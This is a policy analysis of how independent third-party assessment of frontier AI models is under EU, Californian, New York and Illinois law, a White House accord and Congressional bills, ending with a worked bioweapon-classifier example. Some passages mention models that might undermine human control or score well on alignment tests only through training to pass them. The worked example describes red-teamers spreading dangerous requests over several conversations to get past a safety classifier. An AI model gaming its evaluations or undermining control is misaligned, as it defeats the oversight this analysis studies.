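The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to do serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Since August 2025, the developer has had to evaluate the model, try to make it misbehave, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

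Article 55 lists the duties but does not specify who must do the evaluation. An explanatory recital mentions "internal or independent external testing", so a developer could leave all of it to its own staff. The law firm Cooley's briefing *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the Act with Californian and New York law as rules under which developers mostly assess and disclose their own risks.

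The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, goes further. A developer that signs it promises that qualified independent outsiders will test its model for each systemic risk, in addition to its own staff. There are two exceptions:

- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process.
- The developer looked early for qualified evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint any.

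The developer decides whether the first exception applies. The exception requires that the developer foresee no materially different way for the model to cause harm, that the model score no higher than the older one on relevant benchmarks, and that no known design difference point to greater risk. These conditions are sensible for a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model, but they work less well once the benchmarks no longer measure improvements, as has happened with Anthropic's clearest tests of automated research. Two models that both score close to 100 percent on such a test look equally safe even if one is much more capable, so the exception would then depend on the developer's view of the other two conditions.

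A developer that uses the second exception must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. But it makes that decision itself, and the terms it offers evaluators can affect how many of them apply.

Evaluators who do take part get fairly good terms. The developer must give them adequate access, information and time, and the Code gives 20 business days as an example of adequate time. The developer may not analyse their test runs without permission, and the evaluators keep control over publishing their findings. METR had no such control when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report in October 2026. However, the evaluators' role under the Code is only to run tests. The developer still judges whether the risk is acceptable and sends its report to the AI Office.

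Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that has not signed must still obey the Act, but it can propose another way to show that it complies.

### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. Their main duties apply to developers that earn more than $500 million a year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. These developers must publish a frontier framework that explains how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. When they release a new model, they must also disclose how much outside evaluators took part in the risk assessment.

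Neither law requires a developer to use outside assessors, so it can truthfully report that it used none and still comply. But if a developer's framework promises outside tests, California can enforce that promise.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly third-party audits. An early version of SB 53 would have required them from 2030, but the legislature dropped that clause before passing the bill.

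### The Illinois audit

Illinois adopted a compulsory independent audit, which California had abandoned. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the act closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the Californian and New York laws, and the audit is its most notable addition.

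The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the developer must then hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the law and assess its internal controls. The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models and follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. The law also sets rules for the auditor's access and for reporting, retaining and publishing the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

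In ISO 26262's terms, this is an audit, not a functional safety assessment. The auditor checks whether the developer did what the law and its own framework required, but does not judge whether the model is safe enough to release. If a framework says that the company "may" ask biologists to attack its safeguards, and the company never does, the auditor could still correctly find full compliance.

Anthropic already commissions a similar check of its own procedures about once a year. The Illinois law would require such checks, including from competitors that have no such arrangement. Developers would still choose and pay their auditors, as the factories in Gujarat did under the old rules.

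Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the maximum penalty as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For any company large enough to fall under the audit rule, $3 million is at most 0.6 percent of revenue, whereas EU fines can reach 3 percent. Developers would struggle to avoid the law by leaving the market, though, since lawmakers estimate that Illinois, California and New York together make up about 40 percent of the American AI market, as Dougherty (2026) reports.

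| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A signatory's model has systemic risk | More than 10²⁶ calculations and $500 million in revenue | Much the same as in California |
| What outsiders must do | Test the model, unless an exception applies | Nothing | Audit compliance and internal controls every year |
| Who picks and pays them | The developer picks them, and normally pays if they charge a fee | The developer, if it uses any | The developer |
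| What they see | Adequate access to the model and information about it | Whatever the developer allows | What the law's access rules provide, with protection for proprietary information |
| What the public sees | A summary of the developer's report, where needed to deal with the risk | The framework, risk summaries and how far outsiders took part | Audit results, under the law's publication rules |
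| Start | August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | January 2026 in California, January 2027 in New York | January 2028 |

Unlike IEC 61508, none of these laws requires assessors to be more independent when the danger is greater. Computing power and revenue give some indication of how capable a model may be and how many people use it. But a small company with a very dangerous model would escape the Illinois audit, while a large company needs the same kind of audit whether its models could help kill five people or five million.

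### Rules for the auditors themselves

*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, from the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, groups California and Virginia with Illinois. The 2026 measures in California and Virginia address who may conduct an audit and by what standard, but they do not require any developer to undergo one.

California passed SB 813, which has a state agency convene working groups to develop standards and procedures for independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that would check developers' safety practices. It also passed AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Several frontier developers have their headquarters in California, so the register may also affect who can do the audits that Illinois requires.

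Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study the licensing of independent verification organizations and recommend a law, which legislators could consider in early 2027.

A register can exclude incompetent or dishonest auditors, whom developers have little reason to reject if they are also lenient. But developers can still pick the most lenient auditor on the list. In Gujarat, many auditors reported false readings even though they were certified.

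### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that each company promised to adopt "robust internal controls", have an "independent external auditor" assess whether those controls work, and set up a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports.

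Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Trump told reporters that it was very hard for anyone to come in and examine such complex models, which is close to the developers' argument about expertise.

The accord originally had no dates, but in early December the companies agreed on some with the administration's Super Intelligence Force. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for its safety controls, and it aims to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their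 work.

The companies will therefore choose and pay the auditors, who will examine controls whose standards the companies set themselves. IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), which relays reporting by Semafor, says that nobody has fully defined the "key areas" that the controls must monitor.

If xAI has no safety department, as Elon Musk has remarked, the accord may still bring it an internal team. The promised auditors would also arrive a year before the Illinois duty begins. The accord adds less for Anthropic and OpenAI, which had already invited outside evaluators or were about to.

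### Three proposals in Congress

The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn these steps into law "over time". *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals from members of Congress for going further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

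**The FRONTIER Act** is the oldest of these. Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the first version in July 2026 with cosponsors from both parties. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes requirements that vary with a developer's size and include independent audits. Democrat Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, which relies on independent verification organizations (IVOs) and sets no binding federal safety standards.

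**The MONITOR Act**, from Democratic senator Adam Schiff, also relies on IVOs, but it would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, much as a manufacturer needs a type certificate for an airliner.

**The SAFE AI Act** would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Developers would be liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. The government could also limit how fast a developer's models gain new capabilities.

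This is the only proposal under which the evaluators would not work for a private organisation. They could stay without the company's consent, like the bank supervisors to whom Dario Amodei compared embedded evaluators. Testing before internal use would also cover models that the public never sees. But it might not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, since that happened during a test.

Under FRONTIER and MONITOR, the IVOs' independence depends largely on who selects and pays them. If developers do, IVOs have the same reason to please them that any auditor has to please a client, although under MONITOR an official would still have to approve the release. The SAFE evaluators would avoid that problem but would need a far larger and more stable employer than the current American testing institute.

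SAFE is still a discussion draft, with two Democratic sponsors and one Republican. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. The other two are bills, but neither chamber has passed them. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Any bills that the current Congress has not passed will lapse when it ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to start again. According to Duball, Trump also still opposes federal legislation.

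A different federal law could weaken existing requirements. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considers it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thinks it is stronger in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than no new law because it would override so much state law. Depending on its final wording, such a law might end the Illinois audit requirement before the first audit takes place. Mowshowitz also relays an objection from another critic, Nathan Calvin, that the draft seems to make it very hard for the federal government to block a model. Amodei replied to Calvin that Anthropic had made some mistakes but that he was proud of its overall record.

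### Objections to compulsory audits

The industry's most practical objection is that there are too few auditors. While the Illinois bill was before the legislature, the trade group CCIA argued that no credible system of independent AI audits existed yet, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. Even 18 months is a short time to build one. Lawmakers moved the start date from 2027 to 2028 and clarified what qualifications an auditor needs, as Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports. They also added procedures to protect proprietary information, partly in response to concerns from Anthropic.

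The extra year is a reasonable concession, because few firms will train auditors before they know that someone must hire them. The objection also became somewhat weaker in December, when six companies agreed to hire an auditor within the month. If there aren't enough competent auditors for that, some of these first audits will be superficial.

Another objection is that auditors have no agreed standard to apply. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from CDT, a digital rights organisation that sees real benefits in outside assessment, calls it "notoriously difficult" to build tests that measure what assessors want to know. There is also little agreement on the key risks. Illinois avoids most of this problem by having auditors check compliance, so they don't have to decide how much risk is acceptable. But the state's reference to generally accepted standards and best practices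 assumes that these exist, and for frontier AI they are still rudimentary. California's approach is to have working groups write the standards.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the Senate in September for audits that are "both mandatory and conducted independently". They also want the government, not the companies, to set binding safety standards. Without such standards, a compulsory audit can only hold a company to its own promises, which may be inadequate.

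Critics of the industry worry that a developer could answer a lawsuit or public concern by pointing to a clean audit that never considered whether its model was safe. California's SB 813 gave grounds for this worry. As introduced in 2025, it would have given developers certified by an approved private body a legal defence against some claims for harm. The Transparency Coalition describes the enacted version as a mandate to develop standards and procedures, and mentions no such defence.

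Illinois lawmakers added a clause specifying that their law does not give private citizens a right to sue. Someone harmed by a model may still have a claim under other laws, so the clause does not make developers immune. The SAFE AI Act deals with the problem more directly by making developers liable.

The Transparency Coalition expects reputation to keep auditors honest, and gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's accounts. The example also supports the critics, because Andersen's reputation did not stop it from approving those accounts, and investors who relied on them had already lost their money by the time the firm collapsed.

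### How much independence each instrument compels

The ranking below gives most weight to whether a developer can avoid outside scrutiny, then to who controls the outside assessors and what they can stop. It treats the proposals as if they had become law.

| Rank | Instrument | What it compels | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SAFE AI Act | Testing by government evaluators inside the company; the government can block a release | Discussion draft |
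| 2 | MONITOR Act | Checks by IVOs and government approval before release | Bill |
| 3 | FRONTIER Act | Checks by IVOs; the government can block dangerous models | Bill |
| 4 | Illinois SB 315 | A yearly compliance audit by a third party that the developer hires | Law; audits start in 2028 |
| 5 | EU AI Act with the Code of Practice | Outside tests for signatories, with two exceptions | In force |
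| 6 | California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Disclosure of whether outsiders took part | In force in California; New York follows in January 2027 |
| 7 | White House accord | Nothing in law | Signed; auditors due by 31 December 2026 |

Whether Illinois should rank above the EU is debatable. Illinois ranks higher because a large developer cannot opt out, whereas the EU's Code is voluntary and lets signatories decide whether an exception applies. But the EU's evaluators test the model itself, usually before release, while the Illinois auditor need not test it. Until 2028 the EU's rules are also stronger in practice, partly because the Commission can order its own evaluation.

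## Proposals for graded independence in frontier AI assessment

No law yet requires the assessors of a frontier model to be more independent when the model is more dangerous. The most detailed proposal for a graded system comes from Brundage and colleagues, who set out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026. The levels measure how much an audit relies on the developer's word, whereas IEC 61508 grades the assessor's separation from the developer. But Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be more independent at each higher level.

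### The four AI Assurance Levels

An AAL-1 audit covers one AI system and usually takes a few weeks. The auditors can query several versions of the model, read its chain of thought and switch off the classifiers that block dangerous requests. They take most of the company's statements about its training and procedures at face value. They can detect dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and obvious gaps between the company's policies and its documents, but they cannot tell whether staff follow those documents. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Brundage and colleagues count METR's October 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first audits at this level.

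An AAL-2 audit takes months and covers the company's practices and one or more systems. The auditors see some of the model's internal workings, samples of training logs, records of release decisions and information on past incidents, and they interview staff in several departments. They rerun some of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. They could catch a company that reported only its favourable results. They still assume that the areas they sampled are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them.

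At AAL-3, the lead auditor stays for several years, can examine any system or decision, and monitors training and deployment continuously. The auditors also account for the company's computing power, which would expose a large undisclosed training run. They could detect most concealment, but they have to assume that their monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent.

Brundage and colleagues designed AAL-4 to hold up against a company that exploits every opportunity to cheat. The auditors use tamper-evident logs and hardware that lets them verify what it ran, inspect sites at short notice, and take apart sample chips to look for tampering. Several independently selected teams work without relying on one another, so their errors should be less correlated. Such audits could verify compliance with an agreement between the United States and China on AI safety. Cheating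 would require a completely new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography.

Anthropic's 11-month gap in its biological classifiers illustrates the difference between the levels. An AAL-1 auditor who tested only the public product would have missed it. An AAL-2 auditor would have found it only if the sample included the contractor platforms. At AAL-3, continuous monitoring of every deployment should have revealed it quickly.

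| Level | Independence required | Estimated cost | When feasible (January 2026 forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Standard disclosure of conflicts of interest | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | Waiting periods between jobs, income from several sources, disclosed terms of engagement | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Stricter financial disclosure, payment from someone other than the developer, an oversight body that receives the full report | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
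| AAL-4 | Several separately selected teams, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The cost estimates are very uncertain, and the last two dates assume large investments that had not yet begun. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic suggests that the forecast for AAL-2 was roughly right about access, although METR studied the pace of research and did not audit the company's safety practices.

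Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. As an illustration, they define a leading company as one that has produced, within the past year, a system no more than three months behind the best. These companies could easily afford the cost, since $1 million is 0.2 percent of revenue for a developer at the $500 million revenue threshold in Californian law.

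The proposal does not specify which dangers require AAL-3 or AAL-4. IEC's tables, by contrast, set a minimum level of independence based on the potential harm. Without such a rule, a developer can always argue that a cheaper audit is enough.

In *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, Buck, who works at Redwood Research, objects instead that the proposal conflates the work of an evaluator, who produces facts, for example by attacking a safeguard, with that of an assessor, who judges what all the facts imply. Buck sees little benefit in one organisation doing both, because the skills differ and developers will probably have to supply most of the facts anyway. Brundage and colleagues partly allow for this by letting a lead auditor hire specialists. But if most facts come from the developer, somebody has to check them, and the AALs at least make clear how far anyone has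 checked them.

### Paying, choosing and supervising auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose a public register of auditors' financial ties and would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in a company they audit. They would also require waiting periods before auditors join a developer and before developers' staff become auditors. Standard contracts would set minimum requirements for access and reporting.

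Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* points out that many assessors are small organisations that could easily become dependent on a developer's money. Brundage and colleagues list other possible sources of funding: insurers, a pool run by a regulator, a levy on the industry, and businesses that use the models. They recommend none of these because there is little evidence on which works best, but they want to see progress by the end of 2026.

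Insurers have good reason to want accurate audits, since they lose money if an auditor understates a risk they cover. This incentive works less well for catastrophes, because an event such as an engineered pandemic would cost far more than any insurer could pay. Brundage and colleagues themselves expect insurance to be most useful for ordinary operational risks.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes further and proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits. Participating companies would fund the system through a fee. This would change both who chooses the auditor and who pays, as the Gujarat experiment did. However, the fee is optional, so a developer that feared a strict auditor could stay out. The proposal also responds to court decisions that have weakened the independence of federal agencies,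 and a federal clearinghouse could come under political pressure too.

The auditors also need oversight. Brundage and colleagues propose a body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal to supervise the auditors of listed companies. The AI version would set standards, inspect audits, and fine auditors or revoke their accreditation. Several governments could appoint and remove its board members, a significant share of whom would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries.

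The oversight body could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, much as the engineering colleges in Gujarat repeated pollution readings. This would work better for factual claims than for judgements about whether a model is safe.

In Europe, the think tank interface wants the EU AI Office to accredit evaluators, and wants both the office and member states to support them with grants and competitions. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) relays a report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body to test models before release. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had proposed one similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that supervises American stockbrokers. No single developer could easily dismiss such a body, but if the developers governed it together, it might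 still be lenient about risks that none of them wanted to spend money on.

### Outside assessment at the developer's choice

The main alternative to fixed levels leaves the decision with the developer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which describes practices among its member companies, presents outside assessment as a complement to internal work and not a replacement. Developers bring in outsiders "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". Outsiders can serve three purposes:

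- **Confirmation:** they rerun the developer's tests, examine its methods, or review whether its evidence supports its safety claims.
- **Robustness:** they test the model with methods of their own, which may include attacks on its safeguards.
- **Supplementation:** they add expertise or staff that the developer lacks.

The review of evidence and claims comes closest to a functional safety assessment. By contrast, outsiders who supplement the developer's team and work under its control do what ISO/IEC defines as first-party work.

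The Forum allows for more scrutiny as the danger grows. Confirmation may be enough for a model far from a danger threshold, while a model near or beyond one "might benefit" from robustness tests too. But this grades the methods, not the independence of the people who use them, and the developer normally judges how close its model is to the threshold. The Forum's best argument is that internal teams know their systems better than any outsider. That supports having internal teams produce much of the evidence, but it does not justify letting the developer decide whether outsiders may examine it.

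The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, sets a stricter condition in *Assessing AI* (2025). It says that exposing the relevant risks requires impartial scrutiny, with no constraint on what assessors investigate or how they describe their findings. A developer that decides how deep an assessment goes constrains what the assessors can investigate.

Even impartial assessors can be ineffective if the scheme is badly designed. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a scheme could overlook the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but was apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

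Experts broadly favour outside audits. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Jonas Schuett and colleagues invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society to take a survey, and 51 replied. Of these, 98 percent agreed that leading developers should commission third-party audits of their models. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Risto Uuk and colleagues asked 76 experts about 27 safety measures. Third-party audits before release were among the three most favoured, with more than 60 percent agreement in all four risk areas. These results give little guidance on how independent the auditors should be. An audit that a developer commissions can be anything from a narrow test to a review of the whole company.

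### The objection that there is no standard to audit against

Cotra argues that talk of auditing and verification puts "the cart before the horse". Cotra is concerned about the risk that people lose control of AI, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine that control. A good score on a test of alignment may mean only that training taught the model to do well on such tests. The risk is also hard to predict even a few months ahead, because AI could suddenly speed up its own development.

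Cotra expects the industry will eventually need shared technical standards, enforced everywhere. Developing them requires much more public evidence about what companies do and how well it works. Social and legal barriers make it hard for competitors to share details privately, so they learn about one another's methods mainly from publications. Publication also brings in outside scientists, who would suffer in a catastrophe but have much less to gain from moving fast than developers' employees do.

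This is a strong objection to certifying that a model will not escape human control, but it applies much less to factual claims that auditors can already check, such as whether a classifier covered all traffic. Cotra also considers auditing valuable, so the disagreement is mainly about what should come first.

NTIA, a US government agency that advises the president on information policy, had already suggested a way to audit without agreed standards. According to its *Independent evaluations*, auditors could weigh several factors instead of giving a yes or no answer. They would then have to disclose the audit's scope and methods so that others could understand and compare the results. Brundage and colleagues would keep the goals of auditing general and durable while auditors revise their methods as models change.

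IEC 61508 partly supports starting early, because it requires independent assessment even though nobody can generally calculate the probability of a design mistake. But the engineers under assessment have a list of recognised precautions to follow. Cotra argues that no such list exists for loss of control, so an assessor's verdict would rest much more on personal judgement. This makes it more important for the assessor to be independent and to publish the evidence.

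Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* proposes a compromise for evidence that a company cannot publish. Named outsiders without conflicts of interest would review the company's risk report and its redactions. They would state publicly whether each redaction was reasonable and whether the redactions removed key evidence.

Another unsettled question is what to conclude when a developer withholds evidence. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to follow financial auditors in drawing a negative inference if the company has no adequate reason for withholding it. Otherwise a company with bad news benefits from staying silent. Buck points out that a rating based on the worst assumption may be wrong and therefore easy to dismiss. The website AI Lab Watch rated Google poorly on security for disclosing little, and some Google DeepMind employees found the ratings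 less credible as a result. An assessor can avoid this problem by giving both a best estimate of the risk and a separate verdict on whether the company has shown the risk to be acceptable. METR did roughly this when it agreed that a risk was low but called Anthropic's argument inadequate.

### A worked example: a model that might help make a biological weapon

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in eight weeks. Its tests cannot rule out that the model would help people with basic training make a known biological weapon. The developer argues that release is still safe because a classifier blocks 99 percent of dangerous requests.

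Someone independent of the product team first has to check the developer's danger rating, as with a hazard analysis under ISO 26262. Since the tests could not rule out the dangerous ability, the reviewer should assume that the model has it.

The three grades below combine requirements from the older standards with the recent proposals. They are an illustration, and no standards body has adopted them.

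| Question | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who manages the assessor? | An executive with no role in the product or its release | An outside organisation | An outside organisation under an oversight body |
| Who pays? | The developer, from a protected budget | The developer, at a fixed fee that does not depend on the result | A levy, donors or taxpayers |
| Who chose the assessor? | A committee of the developer's board | The developer, from a list of accredited assessors | A public body |
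| What may they see? | All internal test results, and the staff who produced them | Also the full safety argument, operating records and the model without safeguards | Anything relevant, by legal right |
| Who picks the methods? | The assessor may add to the developer's tests | The assessor | Two assessors, who use different methods |
| Who controls publication? | The developer, but it must publish the verdict | The assessor, with narrow redactions that the report marks | The same, and a regulator receives the full report |
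| Can they stop a release? | No, but they can take an objection to a board committee that can | They can delay it until they have reported and the board has replied publicly | Yes, because release needs an official's approval |

At the low grade, an employee in a separate safety unit checks the 99 percent figure, finds that every test request was a single message, and asks for tests in which an attacker spreads the request over several conversations. If the product team refuses, the employee can go to the board committee. This is a real safeguard, but it depends on someone inside the company recognising a weakness that colleagues overlooked.

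At the middle grade, an outside team designs such attacks itself. Suppose it obtains a dangerous answer in 12 of 100 attempts, when it would expect about 1 based on the developer's figure. The team publishes the result but not the method. The board must respond before the release but may still go ahead with it. At the high grade, a second team also looks for different weaknesses, and the developer cannot release the model until an official accepts that the safeguards are good enough.

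Eight weeks is too short for an AAL-2 audit of the whole company. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining slow-changing matters, such as governance, once or twice a year and doing a narrower review when a new model is released. The assessors would then already know how the developer makes decisions and could spend the eight weeks on the new model and its classifier. The assessors' conclusion would lapse if the developer later changed the classifier significantly.

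Frontier AI assessment should have the high grade of independence because a mistake could cause very many deaths. IEC's consequence table alone would not require everything in that grade. But an AI assessor has far more room for interpretation than the assessor of a chemical plant, so it matters more who chooses and pays them.

Today's arrangements already meet parts of all three grades:

| Question | What exists in December 2026 | Grade met |
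|---|---|---|
| Who manages the assessor? | METR and the British institute AISI are separate from developers | Middle |
| Who pays? | Donors fund METR and taxpayers fund AISI, although METR also receives free computing power | High, with that exception |
| Who chose the assessor? | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve reviewers for outside reviews under the company's policy | Roughly low |
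| What may they see? | METR has access to Anthropic's internal systems, and AISI has tested models without safeguards | Close to middle |
| Who picks the methods? | METR and AISI choose their own | Middle |
| Who controls publication? | Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's embedded team but can still require some redactions | Between low and middle |
| Can they stop a release? | OpenAI has a board committee that can halt a release, but outside assessors have no guaranteed route to it | Below low |

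These are the best examples from different organisations, and no single assessor has all these advantages. On access, the EU comes closest to the high grade because the Commission can legally require access in some circumstances.

A developer could supply much of what the middle grade still lacks without a new law. It could sign a contract that delays a release until the assessor has reported and limits redactions to dangerous or highly sensitive details. It could not create a credible list of accredited assessors by itself, but California's new register of AI auditors may become one if its entry requirements are strict enough.

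The six companies that promised the White House to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 have an early chance to include such terms. According to Stan, each company must also announce a timetable for its technical safety controls by then. An auditor who started before the company settled those controls could still influence them, but one who started later might only check whether the company had followed its plan.
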